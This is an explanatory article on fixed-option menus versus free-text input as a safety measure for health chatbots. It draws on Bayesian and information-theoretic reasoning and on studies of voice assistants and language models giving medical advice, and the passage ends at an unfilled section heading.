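# Limiting Users to Fixed Options as a Safety Strategy for Conversational AI

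## What does it mean to limit a chatbot user to fixed options?

A chatbot is a computer program that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language. Most chatbots accept whatever the person types, but some show a list of prepared choices, and the person must pick one to continue. Often this is for convenience, since pressing a button on a phone is quicker than typing a sentence. But some researchers, mainly in health care, have recommended such lists as a safety measure. They argue that a program that accepts only the requests its designers foresaw is less likely to misinterpret people, and that the designers can test what it does before releasing it to the public.

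Chaves and Gerosa (2020), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, use "chatbot" only for programs that converse through text, without a voice or an animated body. That definition is a little narrow for this question, because much of the experience with fixed lists comes from telephone systems and animated advisers, which give users the same sort of choice.

With fixed-option input, the user can only choose from options the system displays or, on a telephone, reads aloud. The options available at one point in the conversation are called the option set. With free-text input, the user types or speaks in their own words. Constrained output limits the assistant, which must choose from approved replies or actions, or fill in a fixed format, instead of composing its reply freely.

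In an invented example, a pharmacy offers a medicine helper app to people who collect a prescription. The app holds a record of the medicine, and its opening screen has four buttons, for dose, interactions, side effects and storage. A man who wonders whether he can drink wine with his tablets presses "interactions", and new buttons appear for alcohol, food, other prescriptions and over-the-counter remedies. He presses "alcohol" and gets a paragraph that a pharmacist wrote months ago. Because he chooses from buttons and the answer is already written, the program never has to work out what a sentence means.

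The next person opens the helper because her tablets are too big to swallow. No button fits her problem, although "dose" looks closest. Coverage is the share of users whose real need or answer is among the options. If 90 of every 100 people who open the helper have a question about one of its four topics, coverage is 90%, and the other ten have to press a button that doesn't fit or go elsewhere.

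### Degrees of restriction

Free text and fixed options are the two ends of a scale. At the free-text end, the medicine helper would show an empty box, and the man would type "can I have a glass of wine with these?" Free text with suggestions is slightly more restrictive. It keeps the box and puts the four buttons above it as optional shortcuts. A list with an escape option is more restrictive still. It has the four buttons plus a fifth marked "something else" or "I don't know", or a small text box for people whom none of the four fits. At the fixed-options end, the helper shows only the four buttons.

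An escape option has to lead somewhere, and designers have few places to send people. A text box brings back the problem of interpreting free text. A pharmacist on a chat line costs money and must be on duty. An apology and a return to the menu costs little, but leaves the user with the same options as before. Warner Slack, a physician who had worked on computer interviews of patients since 1965, had already asked designers in *Patient-Computer Dialogue* (2000) to provide for patients who do not know an answer or do not understand the question.

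Real systems often vary how much they restrict users' input within one conversation. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Timothy Bickmore, 2018) describes two examples. Woebot, which counsels people with depression, let users type freely at some points, but the counselling moved forward mostly through fixed choices. The Pain Monitoring Voice Diary let patients describe their pain over the telephone in their own words, and read out a list of possible answers only when it detected words outside its vocabulary.

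A system can also restrict users in ways they cannot see. *Health dialog systems for patients and consumers* (Bickmore and Giorgino, 2006) explains that speech recognisers of that period relied on a grammar, a set of rules that specified what a caller could say at each point. The caller could answer in any words, but the program could process only what the grammar allowed. This is not fixed-option input, because the system need not display the options, and a caller may have to find the limits by trial and error.

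### Input and output are separate choices

Limiting what users can enter does not determine where the replies come from. When a user presses the medicine helper's "side effects" button, the helper could show a paragraph written by a pharmacist, or a language model (software that composes text piece by piece) could write a new answer for each person. A helper that lets users type freely could also reply only with paragraphs from the pharmacist's file. The table sorts four real systems by what users could enter and where the replies came from.

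| | Fixed replies (stored or scripted) | Open replies (computed, composed or fetched at the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input | FitTrack: users click a prepared answer, and an animated coach follows a script | NLMenu: users build a question from menus, and a computer works out the answer from a database |
| Open input | Kokobot: users describe a problem in their own words and get a stored message of support | Siri: users speak freely and get, among other things, web search results |

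FitTrack was an exercise coach for inactive adults. Bickmore and Giorgino describe an animated character named Laura who spoke aloud to users on a home computer over two months, while they replied by multiple choice. Users of Kokobot, on a peer-support platform, described a stressful situation and received a supportive statement that another user had submitted earlier. When Bickmore tested Siri, it took spoken questions and often displayed a list of web pages that other people had written. ChatGPT and similar assistants belong in the same cell of the table as Siri, since they compose their replies on the spot.

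NLMenu fits its cell least well, because its replies were open only in the sense that nobody wrote them beforehand. It looked up answers in a database, which is far from composing them freely. *Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* (1983) describes the system, which Tennant, Ross and colleagues built at Texas Instruments. The user assembled a sentence with a mouse, one word or phrase at a time, and after each choice the menus changed to show only the words that could legally come next. NLMenu is still a useful case because it shows that fixed options can allow many requests, since the choices at each step could combine into a great many different questions.

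The line between fixed and open replies is also blurry. Bickmore and Giorgino distinguish a fixed sentence or recording, a template with blanks, and full word-by-word generation. Their example of a template inserts the number of steps the user walked that day. Templates were the usual technique in systems that reached real users. They are closer to fixed replies because a pharmacist can approve the wording of "take _ tablets a day" in advance, but the system still has to fill in the number.

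### From keypads to language models

Computers were asking patients multiple-choice questions in the 1960s. In *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966), 50 patients answered questions about allergies on a cathode-ray screen by pressing one of four keys. Each answer helped determine what the screen showed next. The computer's histories were better than the doctors' records of past allergies, but had less detail on current asthma. Slack's later program screened more than 3,000 hospital employees over nine years. Most found it worthwhile and pleasant, but about half also answered yes when the program asked whether they had sometimes wanted to tell it more than it asked.

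Other programs took free text. ELIZA, also from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. In an example of such a rule from Bickmore and Giorgino, the program replies that it is sorry to hear the user is depressed if a message contains "I am" followed later by "depressed". The rule works for "I am feeling a little depressed", but it produces the same reply to "I am not really depressed" and to a message about what the user's brother thinks. Bickmore and Giorgino concluded that health services could not rely on such programs where a misunderstanding might have dire consequences.

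People who queried databases in plain English had similar trouble. *Menu-based natural language understanding system*, a patent by Tennant and colleagues, describes an evaluation of an earlier system that could not process about a third of the queries people typed, even though the test problems were fairly simple and chosen to suit it. They found that users could not tell why a question had failed. Some rephrased it many times when the database did not hold the data, while others asked for data that was there but in wording the program could not handle. With menus, they wrote, the failure rate fell to 0% because users could not enter a sentence the system could not process. In their pilot studies, every participant solved every problem.

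Telephone systems can limit callers to fixed options by using the keypad. A recorded voice reads out numbered choices and the caller presses a number. Each key sends its own combination of tones, which equipment can detect reliably, whereas speech recognition in 2006 still worked poorly for older callers, children and unfamiliar accents. Bickmore and Giorgino single out Telephone-Linked Care, a family of systems from Boston University that used recorded speech to counsel callers on diet, exercise, smoking and medication. Callers answered by keypad or by speech. *Randomised controlled trial of an automated, interactive telephone intervention (TLC Diabetes)* (2012) describes an Australian version for people with type 2 diabetes, who were to call it every week for six months and heard feedback based on their answers.

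Most of these health programs used a state transition network, in which each message from the system is a state and each answer the user may give leads to another state. An exercise program might ask how many steps the user walked yesterday, then praise an answer of 10,000 or more and respond to a lower one with a reminder to walk further. Bickmore and Giorgino explain that designers kept tight scripts, even as researchers worked on freer conversation, because some difficulties of dialogue, such as interruptions, never arise when the user can say only a few things at each point. Designers can also settle other difficulties ahead of time, such as what an indirect remark means.

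In the 2010s chatbots spread through messaging apps, where users could both type and press buttons. Chaves and Gerosa cite Facebook's count of 300,000 active chatbots on its Messenger service in 2018. Design guidance lagged behind. *Designing for Health Chatbots* (Fadhil and Schiavo, 2019), a survey of 103 papers, took as one of its starting points that it was unclear when a bot should use text and when it should use buttons.

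Until then, the main argument for menus was that software interpreted language poorly. Bickmore wrote in 2018 that general, unconstrained language understanding by machines "is not available and likely will not be anytime soon". That forecast held for about four years, until large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, made free text workable for ordinary products. These models can give a relevant answer when someone asks about drinking a glass of wine with their tablets, even though nobody has written a rule about wine. But their answers are still hard to predict. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, warns that the machine-learning systems now entering clinics are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, and that they can fail in unforeseen ways.

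### The proposal and its two claims

Bickmore, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who had helped build menu-driven health agents, recommended that when a program advises patients without a clinician in between, designers should either constrain what the user can enter or have the user confirm it before any recommendation appears. The advice followed a laboratory study in which people consulted Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant on medical problems and sometimes settled on actions that could have harmed them. Multiple-choice assistants "can be thoroughly validated for every scenario", and the options on the screen show users what the assistant can safely act on. The restriction is also used outside medicine, for instance in children's online games that let players chat only from a menu of phrases.

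One claim is that fixed options make a user's intent legible, meaning that the system, or a person reviewing the request, can correctly tell from it what the user wants. A typed message has to be interpreted, and the interpretation can be wrong. A button press reaches the program as a code whose meaning the designers assigned beforehand. Bickmore adds that someone who sees four buttons knows what the medicine helper is for and doesn't have to guess, as they would with an empty text box. However, intent is legible only if the request matches what the person wants, which requires more than the program registering which button they pressed.

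The other claim is that designers can check the system's behaviour in advance. Suppose each of the medicine helper's four buttons leads to four more, and each of those leads to one answer. That makes 21 screens (one opening menu, four further menus and 16 answers), which a pharmacist could read in an afternoon. The number of routes grows quickly as conversations get longer. A menu with *k* options at each of *n* steps allows *k*ⁿ routes, so six rounds of four options give 4,096. Designers keep the work manageable by letting routes rejoin, so that they can examine each state and each transition between states once. If a reply depends on something the user entered several questions earlier, they have to examine combinations again. These combinations can still be listed in full, which is not possible with free text.

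The Texas Instruments patent *Natural-language interface generating system* had made a similar promise for software that generated menu interfaces automatically. It claimed that a core grammar could be "guaranteed to be bug-free" because it was easy to validate the grammar's settings and prove the grammar correct. That guarantee covered the grammar, which determines the questions a user can build. Bickmore's also covers the advice, and the systems cited to support it are menu-driven counselling agents and touch-tone programs, which traditionally had scripted replies as well as scripted menus. With a language model behind the same four buttons, the pharmacist could still list every request but could no longer read every reply beforehand.

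## Does a choice from a list reveal what the user wants?

A click on "dose" in the medicine helper is evidence about what the user wants. The strength of that evidence depends on who uses the helper, what they use it for and what else they could have clicked.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts these together:

P(intent | click, options) = P(click | intent, options) × P(intent) / P(click | options)

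The left-hand side is the probability that a user has a certain intent, given the button they pressed and the options they saw. On the right-hand side, P(intent) is the share of users who have that intent when they open the helper. P(click | intent, options) is the share of those users who press the button, and P(click | options) is the share of all users who press it. The options matter because the same button can attract users with different intents when it appears alongside different choices.

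In a hypothetical group of 100 people who open the helper, 60 want to know what dose to take, 20 have a question about interactions, 15 ask about side effects, and five have taken too many tablets. The options cover 95 of them, but the other five are the ones in danger. Four of those five press "dose", the closest option, and the fifth, who already feels sick, presses "side effects". The helper shows all 64 people who pressed "dose" the same paragraph about how many tablets to take and when, including the four who have overdosed.

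Bayes' rule gives the same figure: 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.64 = 0.0625. The chance that a given user had overdosed was 5% before the click, so the click hardly changed it. A person reviewing the log would do no better, since it contains 64 identical entries. The log records how often people press each button, but not how many of them arrive after an overdose or which button those people choose. The designers would have to find that out another way, such as by telephoning a sample of users.

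Suppose the designers add a button marked "I have taken too much", and four of the five users who have overdosed press it while one still presses "dose". Only one "dose" click in 61 now comes from an overdose, and the clicks on the new button are about as clear as a request can be. Clicks are good evidence of what users want when the menu has an option for every need that matters, but designers can only add options for needs they have thought of.

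### How much one click can carry

Information theory measures evidence in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. A click on one of *n* options carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, so the helper's original four buttons can yield 2 bits and a menu of 16 could yield 4. Bits from successive clicks add up, so two rounds of four options can also yield 4. A typed message can carry far more. Five words, each from a vocabulary of 1,000, could in principle carry about 50 bits, although real sentences carry much less because they are predictable.

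A click gives the helper less than the maximum of 2 bits, because people do not press the four buttons equally often. The average information in a click is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the buttons, where p is each button's share of the clicks. With 64, 20, 16 and no clicks per 100 users, that comes to 1.3 bits. The same formula applied to the users' needs (60, 20, 15 and 5) gives 1.53 bits of uncertainty before anyone clicks. The clicks remove 1.26 bits of that uncertainty, slightly less than 1.3 because the people who have overdosed split between two buttons. By this measure the helper resolves more than four-fifths of the uncertainty about its users' needs even though it misses every overdose, because bits weight a confusion by how often it occurs and not by how much harm it does.

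*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to choose which question a language model should ask about an ambiguous request before answering it. The possible answers to a question divide the remaining candidate solutions into groups. If there are *N* equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log *N* before the question and averages (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₐ log *N*ₐ after it, where *N*ₐ is the number of candidates that fit answer *a*. The gain, or reduction in uncertainty, is largest when the groups are equal in size, and is then log *n* for a question with *n* answers. With 16 candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them 8 and 8 gains 1 bit, while one that splits them 15 and 1 gains about 0.34 bits.

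Longer lists can gain more information, until the question lists every candidate and the user has to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour a few answers that divide the possibilities evenly. Following this rule strictly would be dangerous for a medicine menu, because splitting the heavily used "dose" button into two equally popular topics would gain about 0.6 bits, while a button that caught all five overdoses would gain only 0.27. Kobalczyk and colleagues' derivation also assumes that every candidate fits exactly one answer, but an overdose fits none of the helper's four buttons. The derivation leaves out people who answer wrongly or say "I don't know".

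Short lists have practical advantages that a measure in bits does not capture. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes a navigation system that asks questions to identify which object a person means. In a test with 20 people, the median time to answer was 2.69 seconds for a binary question and 9.25 seconds for an open one, and all 20 preferred the binary form. Of the open answers in Korean, 89.1% had three words or fewer, which suggests that people who can answer freely often write very little. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a larger choice set may be more expressive and informative, but the answers may also vary more, while people with few choices may feel that they lack control.

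### Inferring goals from choices

Robotics researchers have a general model for this kind of inference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that they preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. The model needs the option set C, a rule that links each option to what the robot would then do, and a reward function r, which assigns a number to how much the person values each outcome. The probability that the person picks option c is

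P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r(c) is short for the reward of the outcome that c leads to. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises it by Bayes' rule after each choice. The framework is still in use: *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

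Under the formula, adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change the probability of choosing each one, because the extra amount cancels. Suppose the dose page is worth 10 to one user and the other three pages are worth 7, while to another user the dose page is worth 3 and the others nothing. Both users are equally likely to press "dose". From a forced choice, the program can therefore infer that the user preferred "dose" to the other buttons, but not that the dose page was any good. If the menu includes an escape option, such as "something else", the program can also infer that the user preferred "dose" to that.

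The option set is often implicit, as when a person demonstrates a task they could have done in many other ways. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may guess this set wrongly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines the consequences of such errors. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashily wrapped packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper one that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

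They then simulated the error. A simulated human chose from one set of routes across a grid with patches of lava, while a simulated robot assumed the human was choosing from a different set. Regret was the reward the robot lost by acting on its mistaken inference instead of the one it would have drawn from the right set. The median regret was zero for every type of error they tested, and they proved that under certain symmetrical conditions the errors cancel out on average. The bad results came when the best route was only on the robot's list and the human also had routes missing from that list. The human could then choose the worst route on the robot's list, and the robot would infer that the human liked lava and long journeys. Mean regret was then 2.059, compared with 0.228 when the best route was again only on the robot's list but the list included all of the human's routes. A few very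 large regrets raised the average, including one of 24.7.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports later theoretical work finding that inference with the formula above is robust to quite a range of wrong assumptions about how people choose. This is not true of a model that treats people as perfect optimisers, which fails under any such error.

People do not always consider every option a program shows them, so a record of the displayed options doesn't establish which ones they rejected. A caller to a telephone menu may press 1 before the recording reaches option 4, and someone who doesn't know that "interactions" covers alcohol may never consider that button. If the program counts those options as rejected, it draws the same kind of false conclusion as the robot in the supermarket did about the peanuts.

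Freedman and colleagues also point out that if the human does something outside the set of choices the robot assumes, the assumption must be wrong, and the robot should fall back on a safe default. A program that handles only four topics can at least detect that a typed message such as "I took six by mistake" matches none of them. A strict menu with four buttons and no text box removes this easy warning sign, because the user has no way to make an unlisted request.

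In the overdose example, the program's list of needs is wrong, even though its list of buttons is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of error with a robot arm. Someone might push the arm because they want it to carry cups close to the table, when the robot's model of human preferences does not include distance from the table. Ordinary Bayesian methods compare the available explanations without checking whether any of them is right. The researchers propose that the robot estimate β along with the goal. If even the best explanation makes the push look almost random, the estimate of β is low, and the robot can treat the push as something it does not understand.

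That check would not flag one click on "dose", because a routine question explains the click perfectly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something the robot has no concept of and still give input that fits one of its explanations well, and that only a lot more input can expose the error. On a menu, that further input might be a user pressing "dose", going back, pressing "side effects" and going back again. None of the needs on the helper's list explains that behaviour very well.

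### Experiments on finding out what people want

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared ways of eliciting preferences from 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had to learn which online articles a person would read, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, or which email addresses they would accept as valid. For up to five minutes, it asked some participants yes-or-no questions and others open questions. Another group instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases.

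Predictions were better after yes-or-no questions than after a written paragraph in all three domains, although the moral-reasoning groups were too small to establish the difference. The advantage of open questions over older methods, in which people label ready-made examples, was particularly clear for articles. Participants tended to find yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a paragraph. The paragraphs may have led to worse predictions partly because people describe their own preferences badly. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

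This gives some support for narrow questions, but it did not test buttons, because people in every group could type whatever they liked. One participant, when asked whether political articles interested them, wrote that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read about it. Another would allow underscores in email addresses but not plus signs. If they could only press "yes" or "no", both would have had to leave out the qualification. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for current models.

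People can make the same choice for different reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, but the choice is equally consistent with a liking for names that come early in the alphabet. In the paper's two studies, 450 people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas, and 449 made 20 choices each between films. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about their preferences, which one group could keep or remove and another could move along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". For the dilemmas, adding these corrections to the choices improved predictions by 4.5 percentage points with keep-or-remove and 2.3 with the scale. For films, the scale improved predictions by 2.6 points, and keep-or-remove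 made no reliable difference.

Follow-up options can therefore recover some of what a first choice leaves out. But participants who had used keep-or-remove for films also preferred summaries of their taste that included their corrections, even though those summaries predicted their choices no better. This is a problem for the alternative Bickmore allows, in which users type freely and then confirm what the system has understood, because they may approve an account of their wishes that is no more accurate than the one it replaced.

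Answering questions can also make people less careful when they check the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Everyone then received one sound plan and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by taking two weeks over an installation that had to happen within one. The people who had answered questions felt better understood. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the plans, against 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, against 39%. They accepted 60% when the fault was in a part of the plan that a question had touched on, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Some of the difference between the groups may be due to better plans, because one group's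 plans followed their answers while the other's were chosen at random from the same alternatives. But the faulty plans still broke a stated requirement in both groups, even when they matched every preference people had selected.

All these methods work best when people have a definite intent, and often they don't. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people screens that an AI system had designed, with components such as budget charts and checklists. When prompted to think about changes, the participants came up with 332. Several explained that a polished screen hadn't seemed changeable, and one found that he could think of nothing better after seeing a finished design. Kim and colleagues suggest that software should show rough sketches and alternatives, so that people can recognise what they want without describing it. A list of options can help in the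 same way when someone cannot name their problem. It can also steer people towards the answers it contains, as lists do in surveys. For example, a person who has taken too many tablets may decide that she has a question about dose because that is the closest option.

### What people ask for and why

Even a perfectly clear request does not reveal its purpose. A man who wants to drink wine with his tablets presses "interactions" and then "alcohol", and someone who plans to drug another person's drink can press the same two buttons. If both kinds of user are equally likely to press them, then by Bayes' rule the clicks do not change the probability that the user has a harmful motive.

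Users sometimes reveal their motives when they type freely, and a strict menu removes that clue. The clue is weak, though, because a person with bad intentions can type an innocent question. AI developers face the same difficulty with dual-use requests, where the same information has harmless and harmful uses. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested language models on sets of prompts that kept the task the same but varied the intent from benign to malicious. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of a single task, and minor paraphrases could reverse their behaviour.

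One response is to rely less on guessing the intent behind a request, which earlier training focused on, and more on whether the reply is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can and penalises unsafe replies according to their severity. The method improved both safety on dual-use prompts and helpfulness in comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-5, which was trained this way, and the earlier model o3.

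A menu with stored replies can work on the same principle. The pharmacist who writes the alcohol paragraph cannot know who will read it, so she has to write a reply that is acceptable for anyone who might press the button. She can write the dose page the same way. If one "dose" click in 16 comes from someone who has taken too much, the page should begin with what to do after an overdose.

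## Has fixed input been shown to make health chatbots safer?

The advice to restrict patients to fixed options is based on an argument about testing and two laboratory studies of voice assistants, neither of which included a menu. Since then, language models have changed what chatbots can do with free text. Researchers have begun to compare symptom questionnaires with open chat, but most of these comparisons leave the effect of fixed options unclear.

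### How much of a menu can designers check?

Users can type billions of different sentences into a free-text system, and the number of possible inputs multiplies when the earlier conversation is included. Bickmore (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, argues that testers can therefore try only a tiny fraction of what patients might say. Testers can estimate how often the system is right, but they cannot rule out a disastrous answer to a sentence they did not try.

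Designers can list every path through a menu, but how long it takes to check them depends on what determines each reply. If the medicine helper offered four options at each of five turns, it would have 4⁵ = 1,024 paths, and a pharmacist who spent a minute on each could finish in about 17 hours. Six options at each of ten turns would give 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 paths, which would take about 115 years. But if every user sees the same ten screens, and each reply depends only on the current screen and the button pressed, the pharmacist needs to check only 60 buttons, which would take an hour.

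Medical advice usually depends on more than the current screen. The right painkiller for a headache may depend on whether the person has asthma, takes a blood thinner or is pregnant. If the helper stores *m* yes-or-no facts, each screen can have up to 2ᵐ versions, so three facts can turn the 60 buttons into as many as 480, and ten facts into as many as 61,440. Designers can keep the number down by letting each fact affect only a few screens.

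Online symptom checkers are far too large for this kind of checking, even when they accept only fixed answers. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) describes Symptomate, a public website run by Infermedica. Its program covers more than 900 diseases, 1,800 symptoms and 340 risk factors. It uses each person's answers to estimate how likely various diseases are and to choose the next question. A typical completed questionnaire recorded 32 symptoms and risk factors. Even if each of those could only be present or absent, there would be more than four billion possible combinations.

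Developers have to test a program like this on sample cases, much as they would test a free-text system. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, researchers gave a symptom checker real cases in which the urgency of a patient's need for care had originally been misjudged. The checker scored 91% for accuracy and 94% for safety. Those are good results on difficult cases, but they are estimates from a sample, the kind of evidence Bickmore considers inadequate for free text. Fixed answers do still help developers fix faults, since a program that always gives the same result for the same answers lets them reproduce the problem.

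The validation argument holds for chatbots with small menus, stored replies and short memories. It fails if a language model writes the replies. It also fails if a model writes the options, because the designers no longer know what users will be able to ask. Even a fully checked menu can show the ordinary dose page to someone who has taken an overdose.

### What went wrong with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

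Bickmore's 2018 study showed that asking voice assistants free-form medical questions could lead people to potentially harmful decisions. In a laboratory over the winter of 2017–18, 54 adults tried to solve medical problems with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Each person had two medication problems and one emergency to solve with each assistant. In one problem, they had a headache and wanted to know what to take, but were allergic to nuts, had asthma and were on a blood thinner. The researchers took away the written description before each conversation, leaving only a card with the difficult medical terms. Participants could ask in their own words, as often as they liked, for up to five minutes. They then said what they would do, and an internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could follow.

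Participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those decisions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have been fatal. Results differed greatly between assistants.

| | Tasks | Decisions reached | Potentially harmful | Of which potentially fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 |

Alexa led to the fewest harmful decisions because it rarely gave people anything to act on. A menu with no suitable option for most users would look just as safe by this count, so a fair comparison would also need to record how many people got the help they needed. The rates are also weak evidence about everyday use, because Bickmore wrote problems that required several facts and had dangerous wrong answers, and acknowledges that they were beyond the assistants' abilities.

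Bickmore's analysis of 44 harmful cases is more useful evidence. He attributed 13 to the assistant, 20 to the user and 11 to both. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the user left out some information, the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question, and the user acted on the answer. Other users began with a complete question and shortened it when the assistant failed. One participant was given a scenario in which a man clutched his chest and fell. The participant described this to Siri, which misheard, then asked what to do "if a guy falls down", read some web pages, and decided to keep the man still and press a clean rag on any bleeding.

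Bickmore's categories give a rough idea of how many of the 44 cases a menu might have prevented. In 21, the user omitted information, dropped it after a failure or split the problem into partial questions. Including the question "Do you take any other medicines?" in a menu could have helped many of these people, if the designers had thought of it. In another 14, the user described the problem properly but the assistant's answer was wrong, incomplete or unhelpful. Some of these errors began with a misunderstanding that buttons would have prevented. When one participant asked how many drinks were safe with the opioid OxyContin, Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then. Other cases needed better replies, however the question was asked.

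The remaining nine cases are the hardest to prevent with a menu. In these, people misunderstood the answer, found it too long to follow, ignored a warning, or initially misjudged the problem. Someone who mistakes one emergency for another will probably choose the wrong option from a menu too.

*Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* supports one part of the case for menus. Kocaballi, Quiroz and colleagues (2020) put short statements and questions to eight assistants, counting the same assistant on different devices separately. Seven referred the speaker to a suitable service after "I was raped", but only four did so after "Someone raped me". Across nine pairs of prompts, the share of appropriate responses fell from 55% for the original prompts to 38% for the reworded ones. A menu user would not run into this problem, because each button has only one wording.

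Nobody in Bickmore's study used a menu, so the study did not test his recommendation against free text. He inferred it from the failures he observed, from Woebot's failure to recognise suicidal statements, and from the validation argument. The inference is reasonable for the technology of 2018. The study also had no group that used a search engine or relied on what they already knew, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from the assistants.

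### When the assistant confirms the question

One of Bickmore's 2018 recommendations allowed free text if the user confirmed the input before receiving advice. His 2021 experiment examined a simple version of this, in which the assistant repeated the question back. Thirty-two people each read four scripted medication questions aloud to a simulated assistant controlled by a researcher. Its advice was always potentially harmful. The experiment varied whether the assistant paraphrased the question correctly and whether it added a disclaimer that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Each participant encountered all four combinations.

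People said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 trials after a correct paraphrase and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. They said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 trials with the disclaimer and in 4 of 64 without it. The disclaimer made a clear difference, but the evidence on paraphrasing is weaker. Bickmore reports a p-value of .04 for a chi-squared statistic of 3.1, which would give about .08 on the standard test.

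If the paraphrasing effect is real, it suggests a risk with menus. Some participants took a correct paraphrase of the question as a sign that the advice was right as well. A menu gives similar reassurance every time, because someone who presses "interactions" and then "alcohol" knows exactly which question the medicine helper is answering. That person may trust the answer more as a result, which is fine as long as the pharmacist wrote it correctly and it fits the person's circumstances. If the answer is wrong, menu users might follow it more readily than people who suspect that the program misinterpreted their question. The experiment could not test this, because it also had no menu and its participants did not choose their own words.

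Bickmore repeated a stricter conclusion from the 2018 paper that systems designed mainly to give medical advice to the public should not accept free-form text or speech. He recommended paraphrases and disclaimers only for general-purpose assistants that people happened to ask about their health.

### What language models change

Large language models have removed much of the problem Bickmore observed, since they can interpret long descriptions of symptoms and use what the user typed earlier. Health researchers soon began using them in place of scripts. *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (2024) describes an animated counsellor, Dr. Anderson, who speaks aloud much as FitTrack's Laura did, but users can type whatever they like.

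Better comprehension does not guarantee better decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) describe a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read one of ten everyday medical scenarios, chose between five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

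When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, on average. That was roughly 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone, and at least 34 points higher than the rate at which participants wrote down a relevant condition. The models did worse in conversation partly because users gave incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only some of the necessary information, and that users added more symptoms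 later in only seven of those. Bickmore had found the same pattern of omission eight years earlier.

A questionnaire could prevent some of the first loss by asking users for the missing facts. It would do little about the second, because the relevant condition had already appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones. Clearer or more limited replies might help users do this.

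The study also found the inconsistency that worries advocates of fixed options. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. All three models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current systems can do. It doesn't follow that people have become better at using them. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real users would do.

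A free-text system can also ask for missing facts. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version they had trained to ask clarifying questions. The 130 participants talked to both about a health question of their own, without knowing which was which. They rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation. These participants could answer in their own words, so benefits credited to buttons may come from asking good questions. But the study measured participants' opinions, not whether the advice was safe. The trained version also showed its answer so far in a separate column, which may have contributed to the ratings.

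### Questionnaires against open chat

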